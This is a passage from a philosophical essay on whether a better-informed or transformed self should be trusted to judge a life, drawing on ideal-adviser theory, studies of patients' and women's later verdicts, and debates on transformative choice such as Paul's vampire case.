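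Rosati also doubts that the adviser could be a single coherent person. Someone deciding whether to stay attentive to other people's feelings or become stubbornly blind to them is also choosing which sensibilities to develop, unlike someone choosing an ice cream flavor. Normally, only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life. An adviser able to appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no settled character on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a person is very hard to imagine.

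Rosati also argues that full-information theories identify people too closely with the motives they happen to have, and so give no guidance on what kind of person to become. Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. The composer may be lazy for weeks at a time and still want to be someone who finishes her quartets, and that wish is among the motives an adviser would start from.

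### Telling the facts neutrally

Brandt required people to confront the facts in an ideally vivid way. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objects that the same facts can be represented in different ways, that each affects what a person wants differently, and that no representation is the neutral one. A surgeon could tell the composer how many bad weeks the implant prevents in a typical year, or show her a film of a former pianist walking past her piano without a glance. Both might be accurate and still leave her wanting different things. Showing her both doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the order and emphasis.

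Velleman also points out that no human can know everything, so an all-knowing version of someone would need a different kind of mind. Many different changes to her mind would make room for the knowledge, and they may produce advisers with different desires. There may then be no single answer to what she would want if she knew everything.

Sobel's 2009 paper suggests how to rule out some presentations. To give each taster an accurate impression, people who run careful ice cream tastings have the tasters cleanse their palates, keep them about equally hungry and vary the order of the flavours. They can do this without knowing beforehand which flavour ought to win. By the same standard, a film of the worst day after surgery is a poor guide to an ordinary one, however vivid. If two equally fair presentations still led to different choices, Railton could accept both choices. He allows that A+ may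 find several sets of wants equally appealing, in which case a person has more than one best option. That is reasonable for a choice between two holidays, but less helpful to the composer, who wanted the adviser to break a tie between two versions of herself.

### Advisers who know less

Much of this trouble comes from the demand for complete information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments don't apply to theories that require less, such as those based on what a person would want if she knew all she was capable of knowing. Rosati herself appeals to "ordinary optimal conditions", which require only that a person be calm and know whatever information is available. Bernard Williams, who had a similar theory of reasons for action, required only that people have no false beliefs, and David Lewis required only accurate imagination.

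An adviser limited to relevant information would not have to live every life open to the composer. She would need to know about composing, lasting calm and what the operation does. This avoids the problem of first kisses and most of the problem of amnesia. It doesn't fully answer Rosati's objection, because the composer most needs to understand calm without the wish to compose, and she may not be able to experience that while keeping her present outlook. If we exclude that experience as unavailable, her verdict stays her own but remains partly uninformed.

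Another reply sets no limit on what the adviser knows but makes her authority depend on the person she advises. Robert Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, begins from the intuition that the standards for judging a person's life must not be alien to her own ends. Shemmer requires that the adviser be able in principle to justify her advice to the actual person, or at least to someone that person has good reason to trust. He imagines a fully informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require, and who then wants his actual self to convert. The actual self has no reason to follow this advice, even though the adviser is fully informed.

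Shemmer's requirement works well for the composer. If her adviser says, "You think calm is the same as numbness, and it isn't," she is correcting a mistake that the composer can recognise. If the adviser can only say, "You won't mind about the music," she is making a prediction that the composer already accepted when she refused. Shemmer does not think the requirement rescues the theory as an account of wellbeing, because what an adviser could justify to someone may fall short of what we ordinarily think is good for that person. The requirement is more promising as a test of whether a better-informed self should be listened to.

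### Knowledge, skill and attachment

Living a certain way can give someone at least three things that affect how they later judge that life: knowledge of what it is like, skill in appreciating what it offers, and attachment to it. These usually develop together, which is why people who have lived both ways seem to have a single kind of authority.

Trying a new food can change someone's verdict just by giving her knowledge. Sobel imagines someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if she tasted it. When she does, her verdict changes because she has learned what pineapple tastes like, though the kind of taste she enjoys may be the same as before. Before tasting it, she could only guess at the flavour, so she had no rival opinion about it. Elizabeth Harman argues that other people's testimony can sometimes provide enough of this knowledge without the experience.

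Learning to listen to music builds skill. On first hearing a fugue, in which several voices take up the same tune in turn, a listener may notice only a busy texture. After some months of training, she can follow each voice and hear when the tune returns upside down. A teacher can test this without asking whether she likes the piece, for instance by checking whether she notices when one voice comes in wrong. She may acquire the skill and still find the fugue dull. Because the training doesn't determine whether she will enjoy the fugue, it is evidence that the music is worth hearing if she does.

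Musical training gives a person more authority about music than about whether the training was worthwhile. Shemmer describes an informed self who has a refined palate and knows that his untrained counterpart would not get enough from an expensive wine to justify the price. The expert can say which wine is better, but if he no longer enjoys the cheap bottles he used to like, his expertise doesn't show that acquiring the palate made him better off. Years of study may also leave a music student attached to her subject, so it helps to ask her about a piece she can follow but has no past attachment to.

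A heroin user also knows from experience how the drug feels, so people who have never tried it should take his description of the pleasure seriously. But he craves another dose, and the craving would make him rank the drug above his job whether or not it was worth more. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says that an addicted version of him would think heroin an excellent idea, but he does not accept this as a reason for anyone to give it to him now. A former user who remembers the drug well and no longer craves it would be a better judge than the addict, and she might decide for or against the drug.

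The same distinction follows from Sobel's reason for consulting informed desires. The philosopher David Enoch had asked why anyone who thinks that desires create value should want to correct them. We replace a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, but if the watch determined the time, whatever it showed would be right. Sobel answers that a misinformed desire is for the option as the person wrongly imagines it, and that information directs the desire at the option as it really is. Knowledge and the skill to perceive what is there both do this, but a craving can grow stronger without making the user's picture of heroin any more accurate.

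Attachment can still matter to how well someone's life goes. A woman who has lived in a village for thirty years may love it and be miserable anywhere else. Her love helps make the village good for her now, so she has a good reason to stay. It gives a stranger a much weaker reason to choose that village over the next one, since the woman would probably have come to love either just as much.

Friendship is harder to divide up in this way, because nobody learns what a close friendship is like without becoming attached to the friend. Rosati's doubts about the detached adviser apply most strongly to friendship. People whose friendships have ended can still describe them, though perhaps more coolly than they would have at the time. So discounting attachment has to mean asking which parts of an attached person's verdict describe the life and which only express a wish to keep it, rather than ignoring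 everyone who is attached.

Suppose the surgeons switch off the composer's implant after six serene months, and her wish to write music returns. She now knows lasting calm from experience, can still hear what is good in a quartet, and is no longer attached to quiet afternoons. If she asked the surgeons to turn the implant back on for good, that would be strong evidence that she had undervalued calm. If she refused it again, her refusal would carry more weight than her first. It would still not be decisive, because she would be remembering those months with a composer's tastes, and her renewed attachment to music is no better as evidence than the attachment to quiet that she has just lost.

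## What people's later reports show

The composer is a hypothetical case, but researchers have asked many real people to judge a condition they live with, and have compared their answers with those of people who only imagine it. The two groups often disagree. How much weight to give the judgments of people who have the condition depends on why they disagree with those who don't.

### Patients and the public

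Health economists rate states of health on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health). They multiply the rating by the years spent in that state to get quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which health agencies use when deciding what treatments to fund. The ratings can come from patients or from members of the public who read a description of the condition, and patients usually give higher ratings. In a large group of people with chronic low back pain, *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences* found that patients' ratings were on average 0.069 higher than the public's. For such patients, a difference of 0.03 is already clinically important. A meta-analysis of 30 studies of various illnesses also found that patients gave higher ratings, though *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* mentions an earlier,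 smaller meta-analysis that found no significant difference.

In 1999, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger described what they called the disability paradox. They interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outsiders would have thought their lives undesirable. Nearly half gave a less favourable answer, so the paradox is that outsiders expect too much misery, not that disability makes people happy.

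In the UK and many other countries, agencies ask the public to rate hypothetical conditions, whereas Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency recommends asking people to rate the health they actually have, according to *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation*. *Influence of response shift and disposition on patient-reported outcomes* explains that most national guidelines choose the public for reasons of democratic legitimacy. Using patients' ratings can disadvantage patients who need a cure and favour those who need life-extending treatment. Suppose the public rates back pain at 0.60 and patients rate it at 0.669. Curing someone for ten years then gains 4 QALYs by the public's rating but only 3.31 by the patients', because patients rate back pain closer to full health. A drug that gives someone with back pain ten more years of life gains 6 QALYs by the public's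 rating and 6.69 by the patients'.

Peter Ubel, George Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson reviewed the possible causes of the gap in 2003. A man who loses the use of his legs may really adapt, by learning to get around in a wheelchair, finding new interests and gradually becoming less sad. He may also start using the rating scale differently, so that "80 out of 100" now means a good week for someone in a wheelchair. Or he may come to care less about hiking and more about his friends. Researchers call such changes in a patient's standards and values "response shift".

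Outsiders also make mistakes. They think about the wheelchair and forget the meals, friendships and television programmes that stay the same, an error psychologists call a focusing illusion. They overlook how people adapt, perhaps because they imagine the first month after an accident rather than the tenth year. They may overestimate how bad a mild disease is because they compare it with full health, while severely ill people underestimate it because they compare it with their own condition.

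Some explanations cast doubt on patients' judgments. *Whom should we ask?*, a systematic review of the arguments for consulting each group, reports a suggestion that patients find it hard to admit how bad their condition is. It also cites the comparison with a happy slave, who prefers slavery to freedom even though slavery damages his real interests. Philosophers call preferences that have adjusted to a person's options adaptive preferences. *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* points out that patients may instead underrate their health to attract funding. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspect that most of the gap between the two groups' judgments comes from the methods researchers use to measure it.

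The man in the wheelchair may rate his life highly because he has regained his old mood, or only because he now uses the numbers differently. In the first case, his rating is good evidence of how his life feels, and the outsiders were wrong. In the second, he and the outsiders may not disagree. One way to find out is to ask people about their moods as they happen instead of asking for an overall rating. In 2005, Jason Riis, Loewenstein, Ubel and colleagues had 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people report their moods at random moments for a week. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy, although healthy people predicted that they would be. This supports the view that people really do adapt, at least in mood.

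In a 2006 study, Dylan Smith, Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues found that people living with a colostomy rated that life higher than the public did, but people whose colostomies had been reversed rated it about as low as the public did. Both groups had lived with a colostomy, so inexperience can't explain the former patients' low ratings. The former patients may have misremembered what it was like, or current patients may rate it higher partly because they have to live with it.

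Patients' reports can therefore show that an outsider was wrong to predict misery, but they don't show that an illness does no harm. Someone who rates his back pain at 0.669 still rates it well below perfect health, and would presumably accept a cure. The serene woman would refuse to have her implant removed. She approves of her condition much more fully than most patients approve of theirs, and studies of adaptation to illness give only limited support for trusting her approval.

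### Women who had an abortion and women who were denied one

The Turnaway Study followed women in the United States who sought abortions, some of whom were turned away. Between 2008 and 2010, researchers recruited 956 women at 30 facilities in 21 states. *Perceived abortion stigma and psychological well-being over five years* reports that 452 had an abortion within the two weeks before the facility's time limit, 231 were turned away because they came too late, and 273 had abortions in the first trimester. The researchers interviewed the women by telephone about a week later and then every six months for five years.

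In *Emotions and decision rightness over five years following an abortion*, Rocca, Samari and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of 667 women who had abortions. At each interview, the women said whether, given their situation, the abortion had been the right decision for them, and the researchers counted "don't know" as a no. About 95% said yes at every interview. In a statistical model that allowed for dropouts and for differences between the women, the share rose from 97.5% after one week to 99.0% after five years, but the rise was not statistically significant. Among the 27% who had found the decision very difficult, the modelled share rose from 94.6% to 97.9%. Relief was the most common emotion throughout, but all the emotions faded. After five years, on a scale from 0 to 4, relief averaged 1.0, sadness 0.6 and regret 0.4.

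The researchers asked women who had been turned away whether they still wished they could have had the abortion. According to Diana Greene Foster, who led the study, 65% did a week after the denial and 12% did soon after the birth. Secular Pro-Life, a group that campaigns against abortion, gives the study's later figures as 7% at the child's first birthday and 4% after five years. Interviews with some of these women suggest that bonding with the child and other good events since the birth changed how they saw the denial. Women with little social support, and those who placed the baby for adoption, felt worse about it.

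Both groups initially wanted an abortion. Five years later, about 95% of the women who had one thought it had been the right decision, and about 96% of the women who had been denied one no longer wished they had had it. Knowing only that a woman came to accept what happened to her therefore barely helps in guessing which group she was in, and her acceptance is very weak evidence about which outcome was better for her. People on either side of the abortion debate who cite only one of these figures leave out the comparison that shows this.

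A mother who says she no longer wishes she had had an abortion may mean that she loves her child, not that being turned away was good for her. Elizabeth Harman argues that a mother's gladness about having her child can be reasonable without showing that her earlier preference was mistaken. The study's researchers also found that being denied an abortion harmed women's finances and physical health, even though most of the women came to accept the denial, so acceptance and welfare need separate measures.

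The later reports are much better evidence about feelings. Most of these women did not come to regret their abortions, and most of the women turned away did not spend years wishing they had had one. A woman deciding what to do might reasonably want to know both facts. Given them, fear of lasting regret is a weak reason against either option, so she has to decide on other grounds.

These figures may not hold for everyone who seeks an abortion. Only 37.5% of eligible women agreed to take part, and 85% of those completed the first interview, so the study covers about a third of those eligible. Rocca and colleagues found that women who dropped out later had started with much the same feelings and verdicts as those who stayed, but this comparison did not include women who never joined. *The Effects of Abortion Decision Rightness and Decision Type on Women's Satisfaction* criticises the study's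 sample and its yes-or-no question. Its own survey used more detailed scales with 1,000 women aged 41 to 45, but recruited them from a panel of people who complete online surveys for small rewards, which introduces another kind of self-selection.

The disapproval women expected from their communities also had a small effect on whether they thought the abortion was right. After five years, the modelled share who thought it was right was 99.5% among women who expected no disapproval and 97.7% among those who expected a lot. A person's later judgment may partly reflect the views of the people around them.

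### Whether choosing changes what people like

Women who had abortions had also chosen them, and people may come to like an option more because they chose it. To test this idea, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women in 1956 to rate household appliances, let each woman choose one of two as a gift, and then asked for the ratings again. The women tended to raise their rating of the appliance they had chosen and lower their rating of the one they had rejected. Psychologists usually explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having given up something good, which a person can relieve by thinking better of what she kept.

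Researchers repeated this free-choice experiment for half a century before Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out a serious flaw in 2010. The ratings can move apart even if choosing changes nothing. Suppose a woman rates two posters 6 out of 10, but her ratings are imprecise, and her real liking for each poster is equally likely to be 5 or 7. Half the time she likes both equally. The other half, she likes one of them two points more and will choose that one. If her second ratings are accurate, they will include any preference the first ratings missed, and the chosen poster will score an average of one point (half of two) higher than the rejected one, although she likes each poster exactly as much as before.

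A better experiment adds a control group that rates the posters twice before choosing. Their ratings should move apart by the same one point, since their later choices reveal the same hidden preferences. Only a larger gap in the main group would be evidence that choosing changes what people like. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) complained that researchers kept publishing studies of the old kind without addressing the criticism.

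Tali Sharot and colleagues avoided the problem in 2010 by making the choice blind. They asked people to choose between two holiday destinations that would supposedly flash on a screen too quickly to see consciously. The screen actually showed meaningless symbols, so the choices could not have revealed an existing preference. People still rated a destination higher after learning that they had "chosen" it, but not when a computer had made the choice. In 2021 Michal Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman combined 43 studies that avoid the problem Chen and Risen identified and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. So choosing does change preferences, though by less than the older experiments suggested.

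It is less clear how long the change lasts. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes an old study of books in which the effect held steady for half an hour, and another study of jobs in which it had disappeared after 90 minutes. Sharot and colleagues later reported that ratings of holiday destinations were still changed nearly three years after the choice.

An effect of this size can't explain why someone would be glad to have lost the central interest of her life, but it can make ordinary satisfaction less informative. Suppose that having chosen the knee operation makes a quarter of the patients who would otherwise have been sorry feel glad instead. The chance of gladness then rises from 0.9 to 0.925 if the operation was good for the patient, and from 0.2 to 0.4 if it was bad. An observer who gave the operation a 0.5 chance of having been good should therefore raise that to 0.70, rather than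 0.82, on learning that the patient is glad. Gladness is still useful evidence, and delight is stronger evidence than a slight preference for having had the operation, because choosing alone could easily account for a slight preference.

The need to justify one's choice also can't explain the Turnaway Study's results for women who were denied abortions. These women had chosen abortion, so any need to justify that choice should have made them keep wishing they had been able to have one. Something else must have led them to accept the outcome, and attachment to the child is the obvious candidate.

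### Leaving a simulation

People may also favour a life because it is already theirs, whether or not they chose it. Nozick asked whether people would leave their real lives for his experience machine. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave it for reality.

De Brigard gave each version of the story to 24 students. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% wanted to return to reality when the story did not describe their real lives. When they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, 13% wanted to return, and when they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, only 50% did. With so few students, the true figure for Monaco could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%, but people who care greatly about reality should have found it easy to choose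 to return to that life.

De Brigard explained the results by status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates this bias with research in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random. Only about 10% accepted a free swap, although roughly half should have received the item they liked less. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, also mentions risk aversion, which would make an unfamiliar life less attractive even to someone with no attachment to their present one.

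De Brigard's version has the opposite bias to Nozick's, since staying in the machine is the status quo. Weijers (2013) tried to remove the bias in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* He asked first-year students to advise Boris, a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine far more. Rowland (2017) reports in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that 54.5% of 82 students advised Boris to choose the machine, while 16% of 79 students given Nozick's story would plug themselves in. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes about 12 percentage points of the difference to removing the status quo, another 12 to choosing for a stranger, and the remaining 16 to removing other distractions, such as worries that the machine might break.

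Rowland objects that these students may have valued reality but thought Boris would gain enough pleasure to make up for losing it. He rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people then advised him to choose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls the result badly compromised because Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But he did ask them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference. Most plausibly, many people value both reality and pleasure, and also favour whatever life they think they already have.

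Some of what looks like status quo bias may be reasonable attachment. A woman who would rather keep her husband than exchange him for a slightly better one isn't making the same mistake as a student who won't swap a mug. In 2018 Weijers found that 42% of 140 people thought they should accept a place in an experience machine. The share was 68% among 101 people who read that all their friends and family had already entered machines of their own. Many people who refuse Nozick's offer may care less about reality in general than about particular people in it.

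These experiments raise doubts about both the composer's verdicts. The serene woman might defend her life because it is hers, and the composer might be refusing the implant for the same reason. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's reversal test offers a rough check. Suppose the composer had always been serene and uninterested in writing music, and surgeons offered to give her both the wish to compose and the spells of sadness. If she thinks she should refuse this offer too, she ought to explain why each life is worth keeping only when she already has it. Attachment to her unfinished quartets would be a good explanation, but a general dislike of change would not.

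All these people were judging imagined lives. De Brigard's students were not giving later verdicts in the full sense, because their values had not changed. Their answers show how strongly the starting point can influence a choice between two lives, but not how satisfied anyone would be after twenty years in a machine.

### A patient who could be asked in two states

Doctors can sometimes switch an intervention off and ask the same person again. Deep brain stimulation, which delivers an electric current through electrodes implanted in the brain, can relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues, describes a Dutch patient whose symptoms it relieved, but with serious side effects. Three years after the implantation, at 62, he was manic, behaved chaotically, had run up serious debts and could no longer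 make competent decisions. A mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgment returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed.

His doctors could find no intermediate stimulation setting, so he could live either in a nursing home with a clear mind and a body that hardly moved, or in a psychiatric ward with reasonable movement and mania. They asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, when they considered him competent to decide. He chose the stimulation and the ward, so they had him legally committed there.

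The patient's answer is unusually good evidence of what he wanted, because he had lived with both mania and immobility and the stimulator was off when he answered. If he had later praised the decision while manic, his praise would have added little, because mania can make people pleased with almost anything. But he wasn't in a neutral state with the stimulator off either. He was bedridden, and Mill's warning that very unhappy people will accept almost any other life applies to him too. His preference for mania while he was suffering from immobility doesn't show that a life with mania was better for him, though his doctors may still have been right to respect his choice.

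Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, propose asking patients with stimulators about other treatments both with the device on and with it off. They imagine Ruth, who has bowel cancer and a stimulator that lowers her mood. She is competent in both states, but refuses a difficult operation when the device is on and feels able to face it when the device is off. If she had given the same answer both times, her doctors could have been fairly confident that the stimulation wasn't responsible for it.

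Meier and D'Sa consider five ways to proceed when a patient's answers differ. Doctors could follow the answer she gives in her usual state, her latest answer or her earliest. They could show her a record of the reasons she gave in the other state and ask her to reconsider. Or they could redesign the treatments until she chooses the same one in both states. Each has a weakness. For instance, her usual state may change after treatment, and her earliest or latest answer may depend on how the device happened to be set that day.

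Showing Ruth her earlier reasons is the most promising of these ways to find out why her answers differ. She might read what she said with the device on and recognise that she had understood the risks but felt too hopeless to face them. However, she would be making that judgment with the device off. Her doctors could switch it on again and show her the other set of reasons, but if she still gave two different answers, she would have no neutral point of view from which to choose between them. Switching the device off also does not restore her exactly to her earlier self, since she remembers what happened while it was on and long stimulation may have changed her brain slightly.

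In *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (2017), Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert suggest that a change in someone's character or values is not a problem in itself, since divorce and bereavement change people too. They think it matters more whether patients find the change disruptive or liberating. That is a sensible question for a patient who no longer washes her hands compulsively because of deep brain stimulation, especially if she gives the same answer with the device off, but a manic patient's feeling of liberation may be a symptom of the mania.

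## Choosing when the choice changes the chooser

The Dutch patient had lived with both mania and immobility when his doctors asked him to choose between them. People deciding whether to emigrate, enter a monastery or have a first child usually have to choose before they have tried the new life, and often can't go back. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in *Big Decisions* (2006) that ordinary decision theory doesn't cover such choices. L. A. Paul later made a related argument, and most of the many replies to it are about how much a person can learn beforehand about the life she is considering. The composer already knows what the implant would do to her, but she still has to decide whether the serene woman's values should count.

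### Opting, converting and drifting

*Opting*, an earlier version of Ullmann-Margalit's essay, compares decision theory to Newton's physics, which holds for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. For her, the smallest decisions are between options that a person has no reason to rank, such as identical sweets in a bowl. She calls decisions at the other extreme opting. People who opt make a choice that will change their core beliefs and desires, and that they can't undo without enormous sacrifice. They know this when they choose, and believe they have at least two real options. Afterward the rejected option stays in their minds, and they may judge how their lives have gone by comparing them with the ones they gave up. One of Ullmann-Margalit's examples is King Edward VIII, who left the throne for the woman he loved.

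Converts also knowingly change their lives drastically, but they feel they have no alternative, and they typically look back on their old lives as wrong or wicked. People who drift know they are making decisions but don't notice that any of them is a big one. Ullmann-Margalit mentions research on criminals who took up crime in small steps, without ever deciding on a life of crime. The outward act doesn't always show whether someone has converted. Heinrich Heine became a Christian to remove an obstacle to his career, so he changed his religion without converting in her sense.

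The composer would be opting if she accepted the implant. If she instead agreed every month to a slightly higher dose of a calming drug, she might become just as serene without ever having judged the change as a whole. She would have consented to each increase, but we would have no earlier judgment of the overall change to weigh against her later contentment.

On the standard account, a rational choice best satisfies a person's desires, given her beliefs. Ullmann-Margalit calls these beliefs and desires a person's "rationality base". Opting replaces them, and the person can't know beforehand what the new ones will be like. This doesn't make people who opt irrational, since there may be no rational way of opting that they have failed to follow. Ullmann-Margalit thinks they can still act reasonably by breaking the decision into smaller, reversible steps. A couple can live together before they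 marry, and a professor can teach abroad for a term before moving there.

Small steps help less when each one changes the person who decides on the next. The surgeons could offer the composer a month's trial of the implant, but by the end she might refuse to let them switch it off. If she did, they could reverse the trial only against the wishes she had by then.

### The vampire and the missing numbers

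Paul (2014), in *Transformative Experience*, asks readers to imagine that they have one chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All their friends and relatives have become vampires and say it is fabulous. When asked for details, the vampires reply that no human can understand what it is like.

Paul distinguishes epistemic transformation, the new knowledge a transformative experience brings, from personal transformation, the change it makes in core preferences. She illustrates the first with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learns what red looks like only when she sees it. Tasting durian, a pungent fruit, is only epistemically transformative, and a traveller who tries it has little to lose. Becoming a vampire is transformative in both ways. Paul thinks having a first child is too, because the most important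 part is the parent's attachment to that particular child, which nobody can experience before the child exists.

Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, reconstruct her argument roughly as follows.

1. Before choosing, a person can't know how good or bad at least one of the outcomes would be to experience.
2. The value of that experience plays the central role in her decision.
3. If both of these are true, she can't rank her options.
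4. If she can't rank her options, her decision can't be rational.
5. So her decision can't be rational.

The conclusion is that such decisions fall outside rational choice, not that they are foolish. In *Is our ordinary way of choosing to have children rational?*, Paul (2012) directs the argument at people who imagine what parenthood would be like and then consult their preferences. She thinks decision theory can handle the choice if people make it in some other way.

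Decision theory tells people to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is

EU(option) = the sum, over all possible outcomes, of P(outcome given option) × U(outcome).

To keep the vampire case simple, suppose each option has only one possible outcome, so its expected utility is the utility of that outcome. A woman considering the offer could start with this table, in which the 7 is an invented figure for how much she values her present life.

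| | By her human values | By a vampire's values |
|---|---|---|
| Stay human | 7 | ? |
| Become a vampire | ? | ? |

The question marks stand for the numbers that Paul says she can't supply. The table also has two columns, while the formula has only one U, so even if she could replace every question mark with a number, she would still need to know which column to use.

### Choosing in order to find out

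Paul's own proposal, as Chang (2015) reports in *Transformative Choices*, is that people ask whether they want to discover what their new experiences and preferences would be like or would rather keep the lives they have. A person can value this discovery without knowing what she will discover. She can rationally choose whether to have a child, for example, based on whether she is eager to find out who she would be as a mother.

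Some people seem to think this way about becoming a vampire. Reuter and Messerli asked 39 people how they would decide whether to become one. The consideration they rated highest, at an average of 7.18 out of 10, was whether they would be happy to become someone with very different preferences. Imagining what the experience would be like averaged 6.79.

Chang finds the proposal odd for ordinary cases, because people deciding whether to have a child are deciding whether to bring someone into the world, not whether to learn something. Curiosity also gives little reason to choose one unknown life over another. Joining a cult might reveal as much about a new self as becoming a parent, so anyone who prefers parenthood must be relying on something else she knows about the two. Moreover, the wish to discover a new self is a present wish, so acting on it means choosing by present values. The composer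 has a fair idea of the self she would become and does not wish to discover it.

### Estimating what one can't imagine

Several philosophers deny step 1, at least for parenthood. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) says that she knew a good deal about being a parent before she became one. She had partly parental feelings for a sister seven years younger, and she had loved a close friend's baby and watched the friend raise it. She didn't know whether her own pregnancy would be easy or her baby would sleep well, but she had a good idea of what each possibility would be like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul replies that Harman may have had the transformative experience earlier, through these relationships. If so, Paul's argument would apply to far fewer prospective parents than it first seemed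 to, because many people have helped to raise a sibling or a friend's child.

Harman also argues that a person can know an experience's value without knowing what it is like. She imagines a mysterious box. Everyone who has opened it reports an amazing new experience, is glad to have opened it and seems to be living a more fulfilling life. This evidence would make it rational to open the box. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa use a similar box, whose contents everyone enjoys but nobody can describe. Even Paul accepts that a person can know that a shark attack would be horrible without experiencing one. Chang concludes that novelty alone can't prevent people from assigning a value to an experience.

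When reports vary, people can treat the choice like any other uncertain one. Chang's example is Mike May, who regained partial sight in 1999 after 43 years of blindness. Before the operation, he might have estimated a 50% chance that seeing would be thrilling, a 35% chance that it would be confusing and depressing, and a 10% chance that it would be frightening. He had felt all of these things before, so he could assign each a rough value. Suppose he chose 10, −4 and −6, with 0 for the remaining 5%. The expected utility of seeing would then be 5 − 1.4 − 0.6 = 3, which he could compare with the value of staying blind. Richard Pettigrew would also use information about other people to estimate how a person's preferences are likely to change.

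Such estimates require the chooser to know which other people she resembles. The philosopher Sarah Moss defends Paul on this point. Suppose half of all mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who knows only the first figure, and hasn't decided about the epidural, doesn't know that her own chance is 50%. Similarly, a prospective parent may have some trait that makes the general figures a poor guide to her, without knowing which trait matters. This gives her good reason to be less confident in her estimate, but she can still make one, as patients do when considering a new treatment.

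Paul replies that someone who relies on reports isn't basing her choice on what the experience would be like for her, and may not be choosing authentically. Chang answers that people can consider other people's evidence without obeying it. Harman adds that Paul's conclusion is much less interesting than it first appears if it rules out only private imagining and still allows people to talk to their friends about what parenthood is worth.

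Because attachment can distort parents' reports, Harman recommends asking them why they think their lives are better. A father who can say what he gained, what he lost and how he might have lived instead gives better evidence than one who says only that otherwise he wouldn't have his daughter.

The woman's vampire friends raise a further problem, because becoming vampires changed what they care about. Their enthusiasm is evidence of how good a vampire's life is by a vampire's values, which is the right-hand column of the table. To fill in the left-hand column, the woman needs to know how vampires spend their nights, whether they still care about their human friends, and what they have stopped enjoying. She can then judge those facts by her present values. Harman's box example avoids this problem only because Harman doesn't say that opening the box changes anyone's values.

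### Deciding on other grounds

Reuter and Messerli accept step 1 but dispute step 2. They count the value of an experience as central only if it carries at least half the weight in a decision. For example, a woman might give a weight of 0.40 to whether her partner wants a child, 0.35 to money and 0.25 to what parenthood would be like. Her partner very much wants a child, so the whole 0.40 goes to having one. Money favours neither option, so each gets half of the 0.35. Before she considers the experience, having a child scores 0.575 and staying childless scores 0.175. Even if parenthood would feel dreadful, the remaining 0.25 would raise the score for staying childless to only 0.425. She can therefore rank her options without knowing what parenthood is like.

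Reuter and Messerli asked 53 people without children to imagine deciding whether to have a child, and to rate the importance of six considerations from 0 to 10. Discussing it with a partner averaged 8.66, financial cost 8.26 and consistency with life goals 7.85. Imagining what it would feel like to be a parent came fourth, at 7.68, and made up 17% of the total weight. They then assumed that each of the other five considerations counted entirely for or entirely against having a child, and worked through all 32 combinations for each participant. In about 65% of the combinations, on average, the unknown experience of parenthood could not have changed the result.

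The 17% is less striking than it looks, because six considerations rated equally would each get about 17% of the weight. The participants therefore treated the experience as about as important as the average item on the list. To give it half the weight, they would have had to rate it as highly as the other five combined. Some of the items also overlap with it, since people may talk to their partners and read about babies partly to find out what parenthood is like. Still, the study makes it plausible that many people have other important reasons for having children or staying childless.

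Chang argues that they ought to. If May had the operation, he might depend less on other people and become closer to his wife and children. He could know about these changes in advance, and they would matter to him apart from how seeing felt. Paul also allows that people can make decisions of this kind rationally, such as when a couple want children because they need more help on the farm, since they aren't relying on what parenthood would be like.

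### Making a reason by committing

Chang's main proposal challenges step 4, which says that a decision can't be rational if the person can't rank her options. She thinks two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equally good, and she calls such options "on a par". One test is to improve one option slightly. If having a child and staying childless were equally good for someone, the offer of a part-time nanny would make having a child better. If the offer leaves her as undecided as before, the options are probably on a par.

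In that situation, Chang says, a person can give herself a new reason by committing to some feature of one option, such as the bond between parent and child. Her commitment may then make having a child what she has most reason to do. It also changes her, because the options were on a par for her before and no longer are. She can do the same on a small scale by committing to a beach holiday over a mountain one. She can also choose without committing, for instance by having a child because all her friends are having them. Chang thinks any transformation is then something that happens to her.

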